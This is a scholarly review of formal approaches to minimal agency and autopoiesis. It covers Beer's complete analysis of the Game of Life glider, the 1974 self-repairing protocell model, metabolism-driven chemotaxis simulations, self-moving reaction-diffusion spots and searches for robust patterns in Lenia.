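In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and colleagues (2026) object that predicting a system's behavior from beliefs and desires does not identify the mechanism that makes it act. An observer could predict a person's movements perfectly and still not know what initiated them. They also point out that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much the observer expects of an agent. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. The switching agents of Orseau and colleagues reach the second level, but debates about moral responsibility usually concern the fourth.

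When someone raises an arm, muscles move it, motor neurons activate the muscles, and the motor cortex activates the neurons. One can trace this chain indefinitely or around in a circle without finding an obvious point at which the person began to act. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that causes at a single level can't explain the start of an act. They propose a system with two levels, each with its own laws. Discrete states at the upper level, such as beliefs and desires, set targets for the physical states at the lower level. The movement starts when the target changes, and feedback control then makes the physical states match it.

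It is difficult to give the upper level laws of its own, because any quantity calculated from the physical state, such as an average, changes only when that state changes and so can't be an earlier cause of the change. One answer uses several such quantities. For example, a controller might be able to compare the heights of a person's hands or their distances from a cup. The physical state fixes the value of each comparison, but the values alone don't determine which comparison the controller acts to change. The sequence of comparisons it selects can therefore follow separate laws.

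How much this achieves depends on what counts as the lower level. In a brain or a robot, something physical presumably records the current selection. If that record belongs to the lower level, the physical state once again fixes the selection. If it doesn't, its exclusion needs to be justified. Ohmura and colleagues also put aside the question of how a system determines its own boundary. Like the observers they criticise, they treat the distinction between system and environment as a prerequisite.

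### What is really in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". Nobody disputes how a thermostat works, that a person chose its temperature, or that it can consistently be described as trying to keep a room warm, and whether we call it an agent changes none of this. The two sides can also agree about the counter at the turnstile. Someone who thinks the designer's purpose determines what the counter represents can accept that the coin interpretation is mathematically consistent, and Virgo and colleagues allow that a designer's purpose might determine what it represents.

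Knowing how a system is organised can help an observer predict behavior that they have never seen. Suppose that engineers build a robot that responds to sugar exactly as a bacterium does. If the list of inputs contains only sugar concentrations, the two have the same policy, and any as-if account based on behavior describes them in the same way. If the list also includes starvation and damage, their policies differ, because the bacterium repairs itself and the robot doesn't. A complete policy would thus contain most of the differences that defenders of an intrinsic account care about. But nobody observes a complete policy, so knowing that the bacterium makes its own parts is useful even to an observer who only wants predictions.

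One difference would not show up in any policy of this kind. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, a system that receives an input always becomes another system with the same sets of inputs and outputs, and this continues forever. The framework therefore assumes both the boundary and the system's continued existence, as the perception-action loop does. As-if accounts that take inputs and outputs for granted can thus be alternatives to intrinsic accounts of norms, but not yet to accounts of individuality.

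The recent preprint *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* tries to bring the two sides together. It keeps individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry as requirements, but takes an as-if stance towards them where Barandiaran and colleagues took an intrinsic view. It compares several formal approaches in one notation, including the free energy principle, dynamical systems and integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts. It also treats actions as if they were causal interventions. An experimenter who flips a switch by hand overrides whatever normally controls it, and an observer can describe an agent's action in the same way, as a change that the surroundings did not produce. This gives interactional asymmetry an as-if reading without the energy accounting that failed for the gliding bird. The preprint also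 discusses how identity and normativity are linked, since an observer can't say what would count as failure for a system without some view of what the system needs to persist.

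## Complete analysis of small artificial worlds

It is possible to list everything a glider in the Game of Life needs to persist, which nobody can do for a bacterium. A few short rules determine everything that happens in the game, and a computer can try every arrangement of nearby cells. Anyone can also check, cell by cell, whether a pattern makes its own parts or whether a certain disturbance destroys it.

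Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, proposed the glider as a simple model of an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) and has analysed it in later papers. He treats the rules of the game as the physics of a small universe and the changes they cause in each neighbourhood as a kind of chemistry.

### The glider and its surroundings

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer first defines the glider as its five live cells plus every dead cell that touches one of them at a side or a corner. He includes the dead cells because the live ones go through their usual cycle only if the cells around them are dead. There are 17 of these dead cells, which he treats as the glider's boundary, so the glider has 22 cells in total.

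A glider alternates between two shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each shape can face four ways and has a mirror image, so there are 16 configurations. Another 24 cells touch the glider from outside. Here is a wedge on its way down and to the right, with its live cells (#), its dead cells (o) and the 24 surrounding cells (- or x):

```
  - - - - -
  - o o o x -
- x o # o o x
- o o o # o x
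- o # # # o x
- o o o o o x
- x x x x x -
```

One can work out by hand what a single live cell among the 24 would do. It makes no difference to the glider's next step at any of the 13 places marked with a dash, but destroys the glider at any of the 11 marked x. For example, the dead cell beneath the left end of the row of three already has two live neighbours, so a live cell below it would be a third and bring it to life, which spoils the pattern.

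### What a glider survives

The 24 surrounding cells have 2<sup>24</sup> (16,777,216) possible combinations of live and dead states. Beer tried all of them on each shape, with the rest of the grid empty. The wedge survives 72,440 of them (0.43%) and the rocket 22,496 (0.13%). Maturana and Varela used the term "cognitive domain" for the set of interactions that a system can undergo without losing its identity. Beer admits that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

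He then grouped the combinations by their effect on the glider, which gives six classes:

| Shape before | Shape after | Direction of travel | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | rocket, as usual | unchanged | 8,320 |
| Wedge | wedge | unchanged | 21,112 |
| Wedge | rocket, mirrored | reversed | 8,192 |
| Wedge | rocket, rotated | reversed | 34,816 |
| Rocket | wedge, as usual | unchanged | 15,456 |
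| Rocket | rocket | turned by a right angle | 7,040 |

A glider can't respond differently to two combinations in the same class, however different they look to someone watching the grid. The classes follow from what each shape needs to become another glider shape, which Beer shows by deriving each class from the rules. They don't match familiar categories such as food or predators.

Complete enumeration can also prove that something never happens. A glider can survive a change other than its usual next step only if there are live cells in at least two separate places around it. Another glider can touch it in only one place, so two gliders on an otherwise empty grid can destroy each other or pass unaffected, but neither can turn the other.

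### One step of production

In 2015 Beer described the glider as a network of processes. Gaul's *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* gives the definitions in general form. In the Game of Life, a process is a three-by-three arrangement of cells together with its effect on the middle cell. It is a production if a dead cell comes alive, a destruction if a live cell dies, and a maintenance if the cell stays the same. One process depends on another if the arrangement that triggers it includes the other's product.

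Here are two steps of the glider, with a letter for each place where a cell is live:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2
. A . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . B .    F . B .    . . B .
C D E .    . D E .    C . E .
. . . .    . G . .    . G H .
```

In the first step:

- **Production:** F comes alive because A, C and D are live, and G because C, D and E are.
- **Destruction:** A and C die, because each has only one live neighbour.
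- **Maintenance of live cells:** B and D have three live neighbours each and E has two, so all three stay alive.
- **Maintenance of dead cells:** the other 15 dead cells stay dead, because none has exactly three live neighbours.

In the second step, C becomes live again because D, F and G are live. The first step produced two of these three cells, so the products of one step are conditions for production in the next.

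In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul present the complete network of 352 processes, 22 for each of the 16 configurations, and 5,912 links of dependence. Thirty-two of the processes have products that no later process in the network uses, which the paper compares to waste. The other 320 form a closed network. A program can reconstruct the glider's spatial layout from the links alone, and from the layout it derives the same six classes of encounter that Beer had found by trying every combination.

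Whether the network produces its own boundary is less clear. After the first step the glider again has 17 dead cells around and among its live ones. Thirteen of them were already part of the glider, including A and C, which have just died. The other four were part of the empty grid ahead of it or to its side. Nearly all of the 17 would be dead even without the glider, because an empty grid stays empty. Unlike a membrane, which a bacterium has to make, most of the glider's boundary consists of cells that have stayed dead. The boundary also doesn't protect the glider. Because of the live cells inside, many of the boundary's dead cells need only one more live neighbour to come alive.

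### The lives a glider can lead

Testing every combination for a single step leaves out how the surroundings change afterward, following the same rules as the glider. Maturana and Varela used the term structural coupling for the way a surviving system and its environment keep influencing each other's changes. To study this coupling, Beer started a wedge in each of the 72,440 combinations it survives and let the grid run without further intervention. Of these wedges, 4,458 survived a second step, 2,362 lasted five steps, and 2,241 lasted more than ten.

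If an experimenter could reset the surroundings at every step, a wedge could go through 208 different sequences of encounters in five steps. When the grid runs by itself, only five of these occur, and after the second step every surviving glider repeats its normal cycle.

In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) completes the analysis for sufficiently small universes. He maps how the glider responds to its environment and how the environment responds to the glider, then combines the two maps to derive every possible glider life.

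Gliders must also come from somewhere. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, starts from grids in which each cell is live with probability p. There are 16 possible configurations, each with five live and 17 dead cells, so the chance of a glider at any given place is

16 p<sup>5</sup> (1 − p)<sup>17</sup>.

The chance of a glider appearing in a random starting grid is highest when the density of live cells, p, is 5/22, or about 0.23. At that density, a grid of 100 × 100 cells should contain about 1.2 gliders. Nearly all of them collide with something and disappear in the first step. The gliders that later spread across the grid are new ones that form as other debris evolves. For a wide range of starting densities, their number peaks after about 60 steps and then slowly falls towards zero over several thousand. Beer suggests that it may be a mistake to treat the origin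 of gliders as a single event, since they are created and destroyed at nearly the same rate throughout.

To count survivors, he needs a rule for when a glider is the same one as before. He counts it as the same if it lies entirely within the region the earlier glider could have influenced. But a few disturbances split one glider into two. If both lie within that region, the rule doesn't determine which continues the original, so the question about the dividing cell comes up even here.

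### Limits of viability from the rules

To reward survival, the modeller had to label each state "alive" or "dead". Beer and colleagues instead derive the labels from the network of processes. They consider arrangements of 78 cells, made up of the glider's 22, the 24 around it, and an outer ring of 32. The outer ring matters because it helps determine the next states of the 24 surrounding cells, some of which a moving glider occupies at the next step.

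There are 2<sup>78</sup> arrangements, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Beer and colleagues divide them into three groups:

- About 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> contain a glider at the centre that survives the next step.
- About 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> contain one that perishes at the next step. These make up the boundary of viability.
- The rest contain no glider at the centre.

About 0.13% of the central gliders therefore survive. This is roughly half the share in the 2014 study, presumably because that study left the outer ring empty.

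The method still requires a decision about what counts as death. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of the organisation as the end of the glider, and acknowledge that the limits would change if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as surviving. The choice also affects whether earlier results show a glider turning or being replaced. Enthusiasts of the Game of Life know many ways to turn a glider, but in every case that Beer had examined by 2014, the technique destroys the glider and builds another a few steps later. If the definition allowed enough time for recovery, each case would count as one glider turning.

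The results also bear on Di Paolo's argument that autopoiesis accounts only for the difference between survival and disintegration, and that adaptivity is needed to explain why some conditions are better or worse for a system. Beer replies that a glider makes finer distinctions, because the shape an encounter leaves it in affects what it can survive next. The counts partly support this, since a wedge survives about three times as many combinations as a rocket, and an observer could therefore call some encounters better for the glider than others. But Di Paolo's adaptivity requires a system to counteract a dangerous trend before it reaches the limit, and a glider can't do this because it doesn't respond to the outer ring until the effects reach its immediate surroundings.

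In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands doubt that adaptivity solves the problem even for organisms. They argue that if an organism evaluates its condition through changes in its own structure, something must evaluate those changes in turn, and so on. They prefer to look for "protocognitive" properties, mechanisms that existed before life and that cognition needs but that are not themselves cognition.

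### Measuring self-determination

One candidate basis for agency is self-determination. In the preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025) call a system self-determining when it influences its own next state more than its environment does, and under-determined by the environment when the environment can't fully specify that state. To measure these properties, they group environments by the transition they cause, much as Beer does, and apply information measures to the groups, drawing on integrated information theory. They illustrate the approach with an experiment in the Game of Life.

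Beer's figures show that a glider's next state depends on both its current state and its surroundings. The combinations of surrounding cells that a wedge can survive lead to four different next states, so its current state alone doesn't determine the outcome. The glider's state also matters, because 1,148 combinations allow either shape to take its usual next step, and the same surroundings then turn a wedge into a rocket and a rocket into a wedge.

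How much the glider and its environment each influence what happens depends on how likely each environment is. If every survivable combination counts equally, a wedge takes its usual next step only 11% of the time (8,320 out of 72,440). When Beer let the grid run by itself, all the surviving gliders took their usual steps after the second step. The same glider would therefore score very differently if it were measured over a list of possible environments rather than the ones it actually meets. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands conclude that self-determination is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Applying their measure also requires someone to have already separated the system from its environment.

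### Larger patterns and continuous worlds

Enumeration soon becomes impractical. With a second ring of surrounding cells, a glider in a given configuration has 2<sup>56</sup> (about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>) possible environments, so Beer could only sample them. Biehl and colleagues judged in 2016 that his approach can handle metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation, but that it is time-consuming and leaves some notions formally undefined. The later derivation from the network of processes partly addresses both problems, but only for the glider.

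Gaul tried to extend the method to Larger than Life, a family of cellular automata in which each cell responds to a bigger neighbourhood. His example is a 6 × 6 block of live cells in a world where cells influence each other up to five places away. The block's boundary of dead cells is then five cells wide, and 420 further cells can affect the block at the next step, so the number of possible surroundings has 127 digits. Gaul suggests calculating how far the local density of live cells around each boundary cell can rise before the block changes, which avoids listing the surroundings one by one.

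In a continuous space, the processes can't even be listed, because infinitely many of them overlap, and changing a single point has no effect on anything else. Gaul can describe how the processes in an unchanging block depend on one another, but he doesn't yet know how to represent dependence between a pattern's different shapes. Nobody has proved that moving patterns exist in the continuous worlds he studies. So far, the method has given a full account of one small pattern, and researchers could easily apply it to others of similar size in the Game of Life.

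### Is a glider autopoietic?

Researchers differ widely in how strictly they use the word "autopoietic". Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, applies it to still, oscillating and moving patterns alike. *Resilient Life* (2020) tested how a large number of such patterns respond to disturbance and found that few are resilient. At the other extreme, Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, holds that life requires chemical autopoiesis in physical space, which no pattern on a grid can have.

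A glider's live cells are precarious, since each would die in one step if the other four vanished, but its dead cells are not, because a dead cell on an empty grid stays dead. Beer and colleagues call the glider as a whole precarious because a disturbance can break it up. But an undisturbed glider never runs down the way a bacterium without food does, because it doesn't depend on any resource that could run out.

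A still block of four live cells also continually maintains itself in Beer's sense, because each cell has three live neighbours and would die without them. Yet nothing in the block ever changes, so someone who thinks self-production requires activity has reason to want a stricter definition.

"Production" also means less here than in a bacterium, because births in the Game of Life use up no material and the deaths in the same step supply none. The rules do what enzymes do in a cell, but they apply everywhere on the grid and need no maintenance. The glider also fits poorly with Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint, which must stay unchanged during the process it channels, because two of the three cells that cause F's birth die in the same step. The motionless block fits better because its cells stay unchanged.

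The glider shows that one can define an organisation, a boundary and limits of viability precisely enough to calculate them, which had not been clear from Maturana and Varela's verbal descriptions. But it can't show that a bacterium is organised this way, because that depends on which molecules make and maintain which others.

Beer accepts that a physical autopoietic system needs a flow of energy and material. Virgo (2016) proposes starting from dissipative structures, patterns that such a flow sustains, and stresses that they can die. Beer would rather add physical features, such as conserved quantities or reversible rules, to cellular automata one at a time. As a first step, he holds certain cells live or dead from outside, a crude substitute for an energy supply. In one example, the experimenter keeps a single cell alive and moves it one place diagonally every fifth step, and a block that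 would otherwise stay still follows it across the grid.

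## Experiments with simulated cells and moving patterns

A glider needs no food or raw material. In other simulations, material decays, so an individual lasts only as long as it keeps making new parts. The experimenter supplies the chemistry or the rules of the grid, waits to see whether an individual forms, and then damages it, starves it or puts obstacles in its way.

### A membrane that repairs itself

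In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Beer observes that most scientific answers to "What is life?" list either the ingredients of living things or characteristics such as metabolism and growth. Varela, Maturana and Uribe described an organisation instead, and in 1974 they published a computer model to show that a few simple reactions could produce it.

Their world is a square grid with three kinds of particle: substrate, which is the raw material, links, which can form a membrane, and a single catalyst. The particles move at random and react in three ways:

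- **Production:** two substrate particles near the catalyst turn into one link, and the catalyst stays as it was.
- **Bonding:** neighbouring links join together, each to at most two others, so they form chains that can close into a ring.
- **Decay:** now and then a link falls apart into two substrate particles, whether or not it has bonded.

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and unbonded links can't. Once a ring has closed around the catalyst, raw material leaks in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links stay inside. If a link in the ring decays, one of these spare links can drift into the gap and bond to both ends:

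```
intact             a link decays      a free link fills the gap
. L L L . .        . L L L . .        . L L L . .
L . . . L .        L . . . L .        L . . . L .
L . C f L .        L . C f s s        L . C s L s
L . . . L .        L . . . L .        L . . . L .
. L L L . .        . L L L . .        . L L L . .
```

L = bonded link   f = free link   C = catalyst   s = substrate from the decayed link
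```

In the run that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published, a membrane forms around the catalyst in the first six time steps, and the cell repairs a break in the membrane between steps 44 and 47. The three reactions in the simulation are defined without reference to a membrane, an interior or repair.

The experimenters, however, supply the catalyst. Nothing in the model makes it and it never decays, although the whole network depends on it. The cell regenerates its membrane but not the one-particle metabolism inside, so it does not meet Maturana and Varela's own definition. Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoiesis entails both self-production and intrinsic instability, requirements that the links meet but the catalyst does not.

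### The rule that nobody published

The rules as published in 1974 do not produce this behavior. McMullin (1997) reviewed the original algorithm to reimplement it and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results published with it. When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, it worked only with an additional rule, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. They rediscovered the rule in unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

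The rule stops a free link from bonding while it lies beside an intact stretch of membrane. Without the rule, the free links inside the membrane soon bond to one another. Bonded links can't drift into a gap, so the cell can't repair its membrane even though it has plenty of links. With the rule, the links stay free until the membrane breaks and exposes two ends they can bond to.

For 23 years, the best-known computer demonstration of autopoiesis depended on a rule that its readers didn't know about. This doesn't refute the definition, which describes a kind of system rather than how to build one, but it shows how little one can predict from a verbal description. "The network makes links, and the links form a boundary" is also true of the version that fails, at least until its membrane breaks. The cell's survival depends on whether loose links are available where and when they are needed,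 which isn't part of the definition.

The extra rule also makes the repair less impressive, because it prevents bonding exactly where bonding would use up links available for repair, and the rule has no chemical justification in the model.

### How long a damaged cell lasts

*Exploring the Space of Viable Configurations in a Model of Metabolism–Boundary Co-Construction*, published by Eran Agmon and colleagues in 2016, presents a simulated cell whose metabolism and boundary build each other. The model tracks chemical concentrations at each point in space instead of individual particles. Some disturbances destroy the cell, while after others it repairs itself or settles into a different viable form. Agmon and colleagues call its tendency to return to its previous form robustness, and its tendency to change to another viable form plasticity. They combine the two into a measure of viability,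 defined as the cell's expected survival time if the disturbances continue.

An invented example shows why a measure of how long a cell lasts must include changes in its shape as well as its chance of dying. Suppose a cell can be round or dented. A disturbance leaves a round cell round 90% of the time, dents it 8% of the time and kills it 2% of the time. A dented cell becomes round again 20% of the time, stays dented 60% of the time and dies 20% of the time. If a round cell could never become dented but still had a 2% chance of dying, it would last for 50 disturbances on average. Because it can become dented, it lasts for only 20 on average, and a cell that starts out dented lasts for 12.5. Someone who tested only whether round cells survive one disturbance would find that 98% do, and would greatly overestimate how long they last.

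The experimenter has to decide which disturbances to include in this measure and how often each occurs. The experimenter also chooses the reactions, which need not resemble those of any real membrane. In *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Shirt-Ediss (2016) tries to reduce this freedom by starting from the measured behavior of fatty membranes. He developed a model of how lipids enter and leave such a membrane and checked it against experiments.

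Shirt-Ediss also models the flow of water through the membrane, which the 1974 grid omits. When water leaves a protocell and its volume halves, the concentration of everything trapped inside doubles, and a reaction between two kinds of molecule goes four times as fast per unit of volume. One reaction can therefore affect all the others by changing the volume, even if they share no chemicals, an effect Shirt-Ediss calls osmotic coupling. These models represent a membrane's effects more realistically than the 1974 model does, but they don't explain how a cell produces a membrane, because the protocells can't yet make their own lipids.

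### Swimming without sensors

The 1974 cell repairs itself but doesn't look for anything. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, combined a simple metabolism with movement. Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals, and since Julius Adler's experiments in the 1960s, most biologists have assumed that in *E. coli* it works independently of metabolism. Adler found that the bacteria are attracted to some chemicals they can't metabolise, but not to some that they metabolise extensively. Later experiments on *E. coli* and other species showed that metabolism does affect some chemotaxis, and Egbert and his co-authors wanted to know how much metabolism could do by itself.

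Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that uses a material resource and an energy resource to make more of itself. The catalyst also decays, so its concentration falls when either resource is scarce. The bacterium has no sensors. At each step it either runs straight ahead or tumbles, which means that it stays in place and turns in a random direction. The probability of a tumble is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst. For example, a well-fed cell that tumbles at every second step on average runs for about one step at a time and hardly gets anywhere, while a hungry cell that tumbles at one step in a hundred runs for about 99. The cells therefore wander until they reach a place where their metabolism works well, and then mostly stay there.

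In each trial, 100 of these cells started out evenly spread over a square 200 units wide. The team varied what the square contained:

| What the square contained | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| One patch rich in both resources | gathered in the patch |
| The same patch, with an alternative food everywhere at half the patch's peak concentration | mostly stayed where they were |
| Two patches of different foods, and later a chemical that blocks the use of one | gathered in both patches, then left the one they could no longer use |
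| Food everywhere, and later a patch of a chemical that blocks metabolism | moved away from the chemical |
| A patch of food that is useless without a compound found only along the opposite side | gathered in the patch only after picking up the compound |
| Material and energy that increase in perpendicular directions, plus a toxin | gathered where the combination let their metabolism run |

The first four results match observations of real bacteria. The fifth shows that the same chemical can attract one cell and leave another indifferent, depending on what each has absorbed before. The cell responds only to the combined effect of its surroundings on its metabolism, so no part of it represents food or poison.

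Egbert and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept, and they set much of it by hand. They chose the reaction rates partly so that the model would show the phenomena that interested them. They also made the catalyst increase tumbling, because if it reduced tumbling, the cells would swim away from food. The food never runs out, and the membrane and swimming machinery never wear out. A cell that has lost all its catalyst can't make more, but it still exists in the model and keeps swimming.

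Basing behavior entirely on metabolism also has a drawback, because the cell can't avoid a poison until the poison has begun to affect it. A cell that responds only to sugar, however, might stay beside sugar it can no longer use. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of the two strategies and found that each fails to prolong survival in some situations. A simple switch between them was enough to combine their advantages. *Behavioral metabolution*, by the same three researchers as the 2010 model, considers what happens over generations. If a new metabolic pathway lets a cell use a new compound, the cell immediately begins to stay where that compound is plentiful, without a separate mutation to change its behavior.

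### Spots that follow their food

The swimming cells needed a rule to connect metabolism with movement. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2013), in *Motility at the Origin of Life*, studied a chemical system in which the same reaction does both. It takes place on a flat surface that receives a steady supply of food, A. When one molecule of A meets two of B, they turn into three molecules of B. B also decays into waste. If a and b are the concentrations of A and B at each point, then

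∂a/∂t = D<sub>A</sub>∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D<sub>B</sub>∇²b + ab² − kb

In both equations, the first term is diffusion, which spreads a chemical from where it is more concentrated to where it is less concentrated. The second is the reaction, which uses up A and makes B. The last term is the supply of food in the upper equation and the decay of B in the lower one.

Ignoring diffusion, B grows only where ab² is greater than kb, or equivalently where ab is greater than k. If k is 0.1 and food is at its full concentration of 1, B dies out unless its concentration is above 0.1. With suitable settings, the surface develops small round spots of B. In the middle of a spot, B is concentrated enough to keep reproducing. It spreads outwards and decays at the edge, where the concentration is too low. A spot is therefore precarious, and its own activity keeps it in one place, although it has no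 membrane or exact edge. An existing spot can also survive in some conditions where it could not have formed.

When one side of a spot has more food, B grows faster there and decays on the other side, so the spot moves towards the food. The team tested this with a simulated pipette. Adding food drew a spot closer, and adding too much made it divide. Removing chemicals nearby drove a spot away, and when the pipette came too close too quickly, the spot died. Each spot uses up the food around it, so spots also avoid one another, which keeps them from merging.

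When food is spread evenly, nothing drives such a spot in any particular direction. Froese and his co-authors found two ways to make it move. In one, waste builds up and slows the reaction, so the trail of waste behind a moving spot keeps it moving forward. One such spot followed a spiral path into its own waste and disappeared within 1,000 time units.

The other version adds another chemical, C, which feeds on B as B feeds on A. C forms a tail behind a spot and consumes it from the rear, so the spot keeps moving away and the tail keeps following. These pairs of spot and tail move at about 0.0004 units of distance per unit of time, so they would take about 5,000 units of time to cross the surface, which is two units wide. When a pair divides, its offspring usually have tails too. A spot without a tail can acquire one from a passing pair.

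At the chosen settings, spots without tails eventually crowd out spots with tails. Froese and colleagues then removed all the food from a randomly placed square, half a unit wide, every 1,000 units of time, but only on the right half of the surface. Spots with tails now persisted on the right because they moved into the cleared squares more quickly, while spots without tails still crowded them out on the left. Between clearings, a spot and its tail can travel 0.4 units, most of the way across a cleared square.

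Froese and his co-authors conclude that the tail has a function, because it is a distinct part that contributes to the maintenance of the whole. This seems too strong. The tail gives the spot nothing chemically, and the spot can live without it. The clearing experiment shows only that spots with tails last longer as a population, not that an individual spot lives longer with a tail. An explanation of why parts belong to one individual needs a benefit to that individual. Froese and his co-authors don't claim to have modelled a living system or realistic early chemistry, and they note that the spots have no solid structures or separate means of regulating their behavior.

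### Searching Lenia for patterns that survive obstacles

The chemistry in these models is simple enough to choose by hand. In a more flexible world, most rules produce nothing that holds together, and people have found moving patterns mainly by long manual searches. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated search in Lenia, a family of continuous cellular automata. Each cell in Lenia has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being alive or dead. At each step, a weighted sum over the cell's surroundings determines how much its value grows or declines. The version in this study combines ten such rules, with 132 adjustable numbers in total.

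The team added obstacles that destroy any matter that enters them. A pattern can detect an obstacle only when the obstacle deforms it, so its sense of its surroundings is like touch. Moving patterns found earlier in Lenia often died when they hit an obstacle.

The search adjusts both the rules and a starting patch of 40 × 40 cells:

1. Choose a target position on the grid, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached so far.
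2. Take the stored settings whose pattern ended up closest to the target.
3. Run the world for 50 steps with randomly placed obstacles, and measure how far the final state differs from a disk at the target.
4. Work out how small changes to the settings would reduce the difference, make these changes, and repeat.
5. Test the improved settings with 20 arrangements of obstacles, and store them with the position that they reach.

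Early targets are close to the start, so patterns first have to hold together and move a little. Later targets are farther away but the number of steps stays at 50, so the patterns have to move faster. The most distant targets lie in the half of the grid that contains obstacles. When the team removed the obstacles from the search, the resulting patterns were less robust, so distant targets alone don't explain the improvement.

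To count as a moving agent, a pattern had to travel a minimum distance and remain a single object that neither vanished nor spread without limit. The team then ran each one 50 times for 2,000 steps with 24 obstacles, one of them directly in its path. Robustness is the share of these runs that the pattern survived. They compared the results with a random search that used the same number of simulations:

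| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Moving agents | 486 | 30 |
| Moving agents with robustness above 0.95 | 261 | 20 |

The guided search found 486 moving agents, compared with 30 from the random search, and nine of its ten independent runs found at least one that was also highly robust. But a larger share of the random search's moving agents were robust (20 of 30, compared with 261 of 486). The guided search's main advantage was therefore in finding more moving patterns, and faster ones. Its 486 agents are also less varied than the same number of independently found agents would be, because the search often develops new settings from ones it has already stored.

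### What the patterns could withstand

Hamon and his co-authors put the ten best patterns from the search through 45 tests not used in the search. They ran each test ten times, using one kind of disturbance at one strength.

- **Obstacles:** nearly all the patterns survived as many as 48 obstacles, and also larger, smaller and moderately fast ones. Fast-moving obstacles killed more of them.
- **Timing and noise:** the patterns survived when only a random selection of cells changed at each step, though this slowed them down. They also survived random errors in the cells' values, up to a certain level.
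- **Starting state:** the same pattern usually developed from a starting patch with a lot of noise. It could even develop from a simple disk with a gradient across it, but many smaller or symmetrical disks died.
- **Size:** patterns still worked when the team made them larger or smaller. Some began to die at 0.15 times the original size.

The team also put several copies of a pattern on one grid. Many stayed separate when they met, although the search had not involved other patterns. Hamon and his co-authors suspect this is a side effect of selecting against too much growth, because a pattern that suppresses excess matter around itself also suppresses its neighbour's. In some worlds, two patterns travelled together, separated at an obstacle and rejoined. In others, a collision produced a third pattern. The team observed these outcomes in individual runs and did not count how often each occurred.

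Nobody could compile a complete list for Lenia like Beer's for the glider, so Hamon and colleagues treat their survival rates as a substitute. The rates and the list are hard to compare because most of the surroundings Beer tried are dense random clutter, while the Lenia patterns faced obstacles that the experimenters selected and spaced out.

### Worlds that conserve matter

Matter in Lenia can appear or disappear in any cell, so a pattern can grow without finding material. In the 1974 model, by contrast, each link used up two substrate particles and returned them when it decayed. Flow Lenia, which Hamon and colleagues describe as a promising next step, also conserves matter, only moving it from cell to cell. It also allows several kinds of pattern, each with its own rules, to share one grid and compete for matter.

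When matter is conserved, a pattern can't grow without limit or vanish, but it can still scatter or lose its material to a competitor. A pattern that keeps all its matter doesn't need to eat, however, so conservation alone doesn't make it precarious in the way a starving bacterium is. Hamon and his co-authors separately propose adding a need for food or energy.

*Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) introduces a method that starts from the organisation of an individual and derives rules for a cellular automaton from it. The automata are Larger than Life and its continuous counterpart, not Lenia.

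### Does moving help these systems to last?

On the 2009 definition of agency, what an agent does has to help maintain the agent itself. The experiments meet this requirement to different degrees:

| System | What wears out | What makes it move | Does moving help it to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming cell | the catalyst, but not the body | a rule that links tumbling to the catalyst | it keeps the metabolism going, but the body can't die |
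| Spot near food | the whole spot | uneven growth | probably, since it brings the spot to food |
| Spot with a tail | the spot and the tail | the tail, which consumes the spot from behind | it helps the population where clearings occur |
| Lenia pattern | any part that its surroundings no longer support | growth at the front and loss at the back | no, it brings the pattern into contact with obstacles |

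The spot near food is the best evidence that self-maintenance and behavior can support each other, because nobody had to connect the two. The reaction that maintains the spot also moves it towards the food it needs. In the swimming cell, self-maintenance and behavior support each other only because the experimenters connected them the right way round, although evolution could presumably have done the same in a real bacterium.

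The Lenia patterns show that behavior can also fail to serve self-maintenance. They maintain themselves while they move and recover from damage on the way, but they would need less recovery if they stayed still. Most of the stable patterns that the random search found stayed still. The experiments therefore support the claim that behavior can arise from self-maintenance, but not the stronger claim that it generally serves it.

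A more direct test would compare how long copies of the same system survive with and without the ability to adjust their movement. This would be similar to scrambling a forager's information to see how much its survival depends on that information. The swimming cells could be tested this way only if the simulation were changed so that they could die.

### Selection and the experimenter's goal

The patterns in Lenia exist because a search rewarded them for approaching a target, which looks like the designer's reward in another form. Gershenson and colleagues draw a related contrast between evolutionary algorithms, in which a "central authority" decides which individuals are the fittest, and open-ended evolution, in which individuals interact without one.

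The target plays no part once the search for rules is over. The finished rules contain no coordinates, and nothing happens to a pattern that misses the place it was selected to reach. But if an obstacle breaks the pattern up, it ceases to exist, whether or not anyone is measuring its performance. Reaching the target was therefore only the experimenters' goal, while holding together is at least a condition of the pattern's existence.

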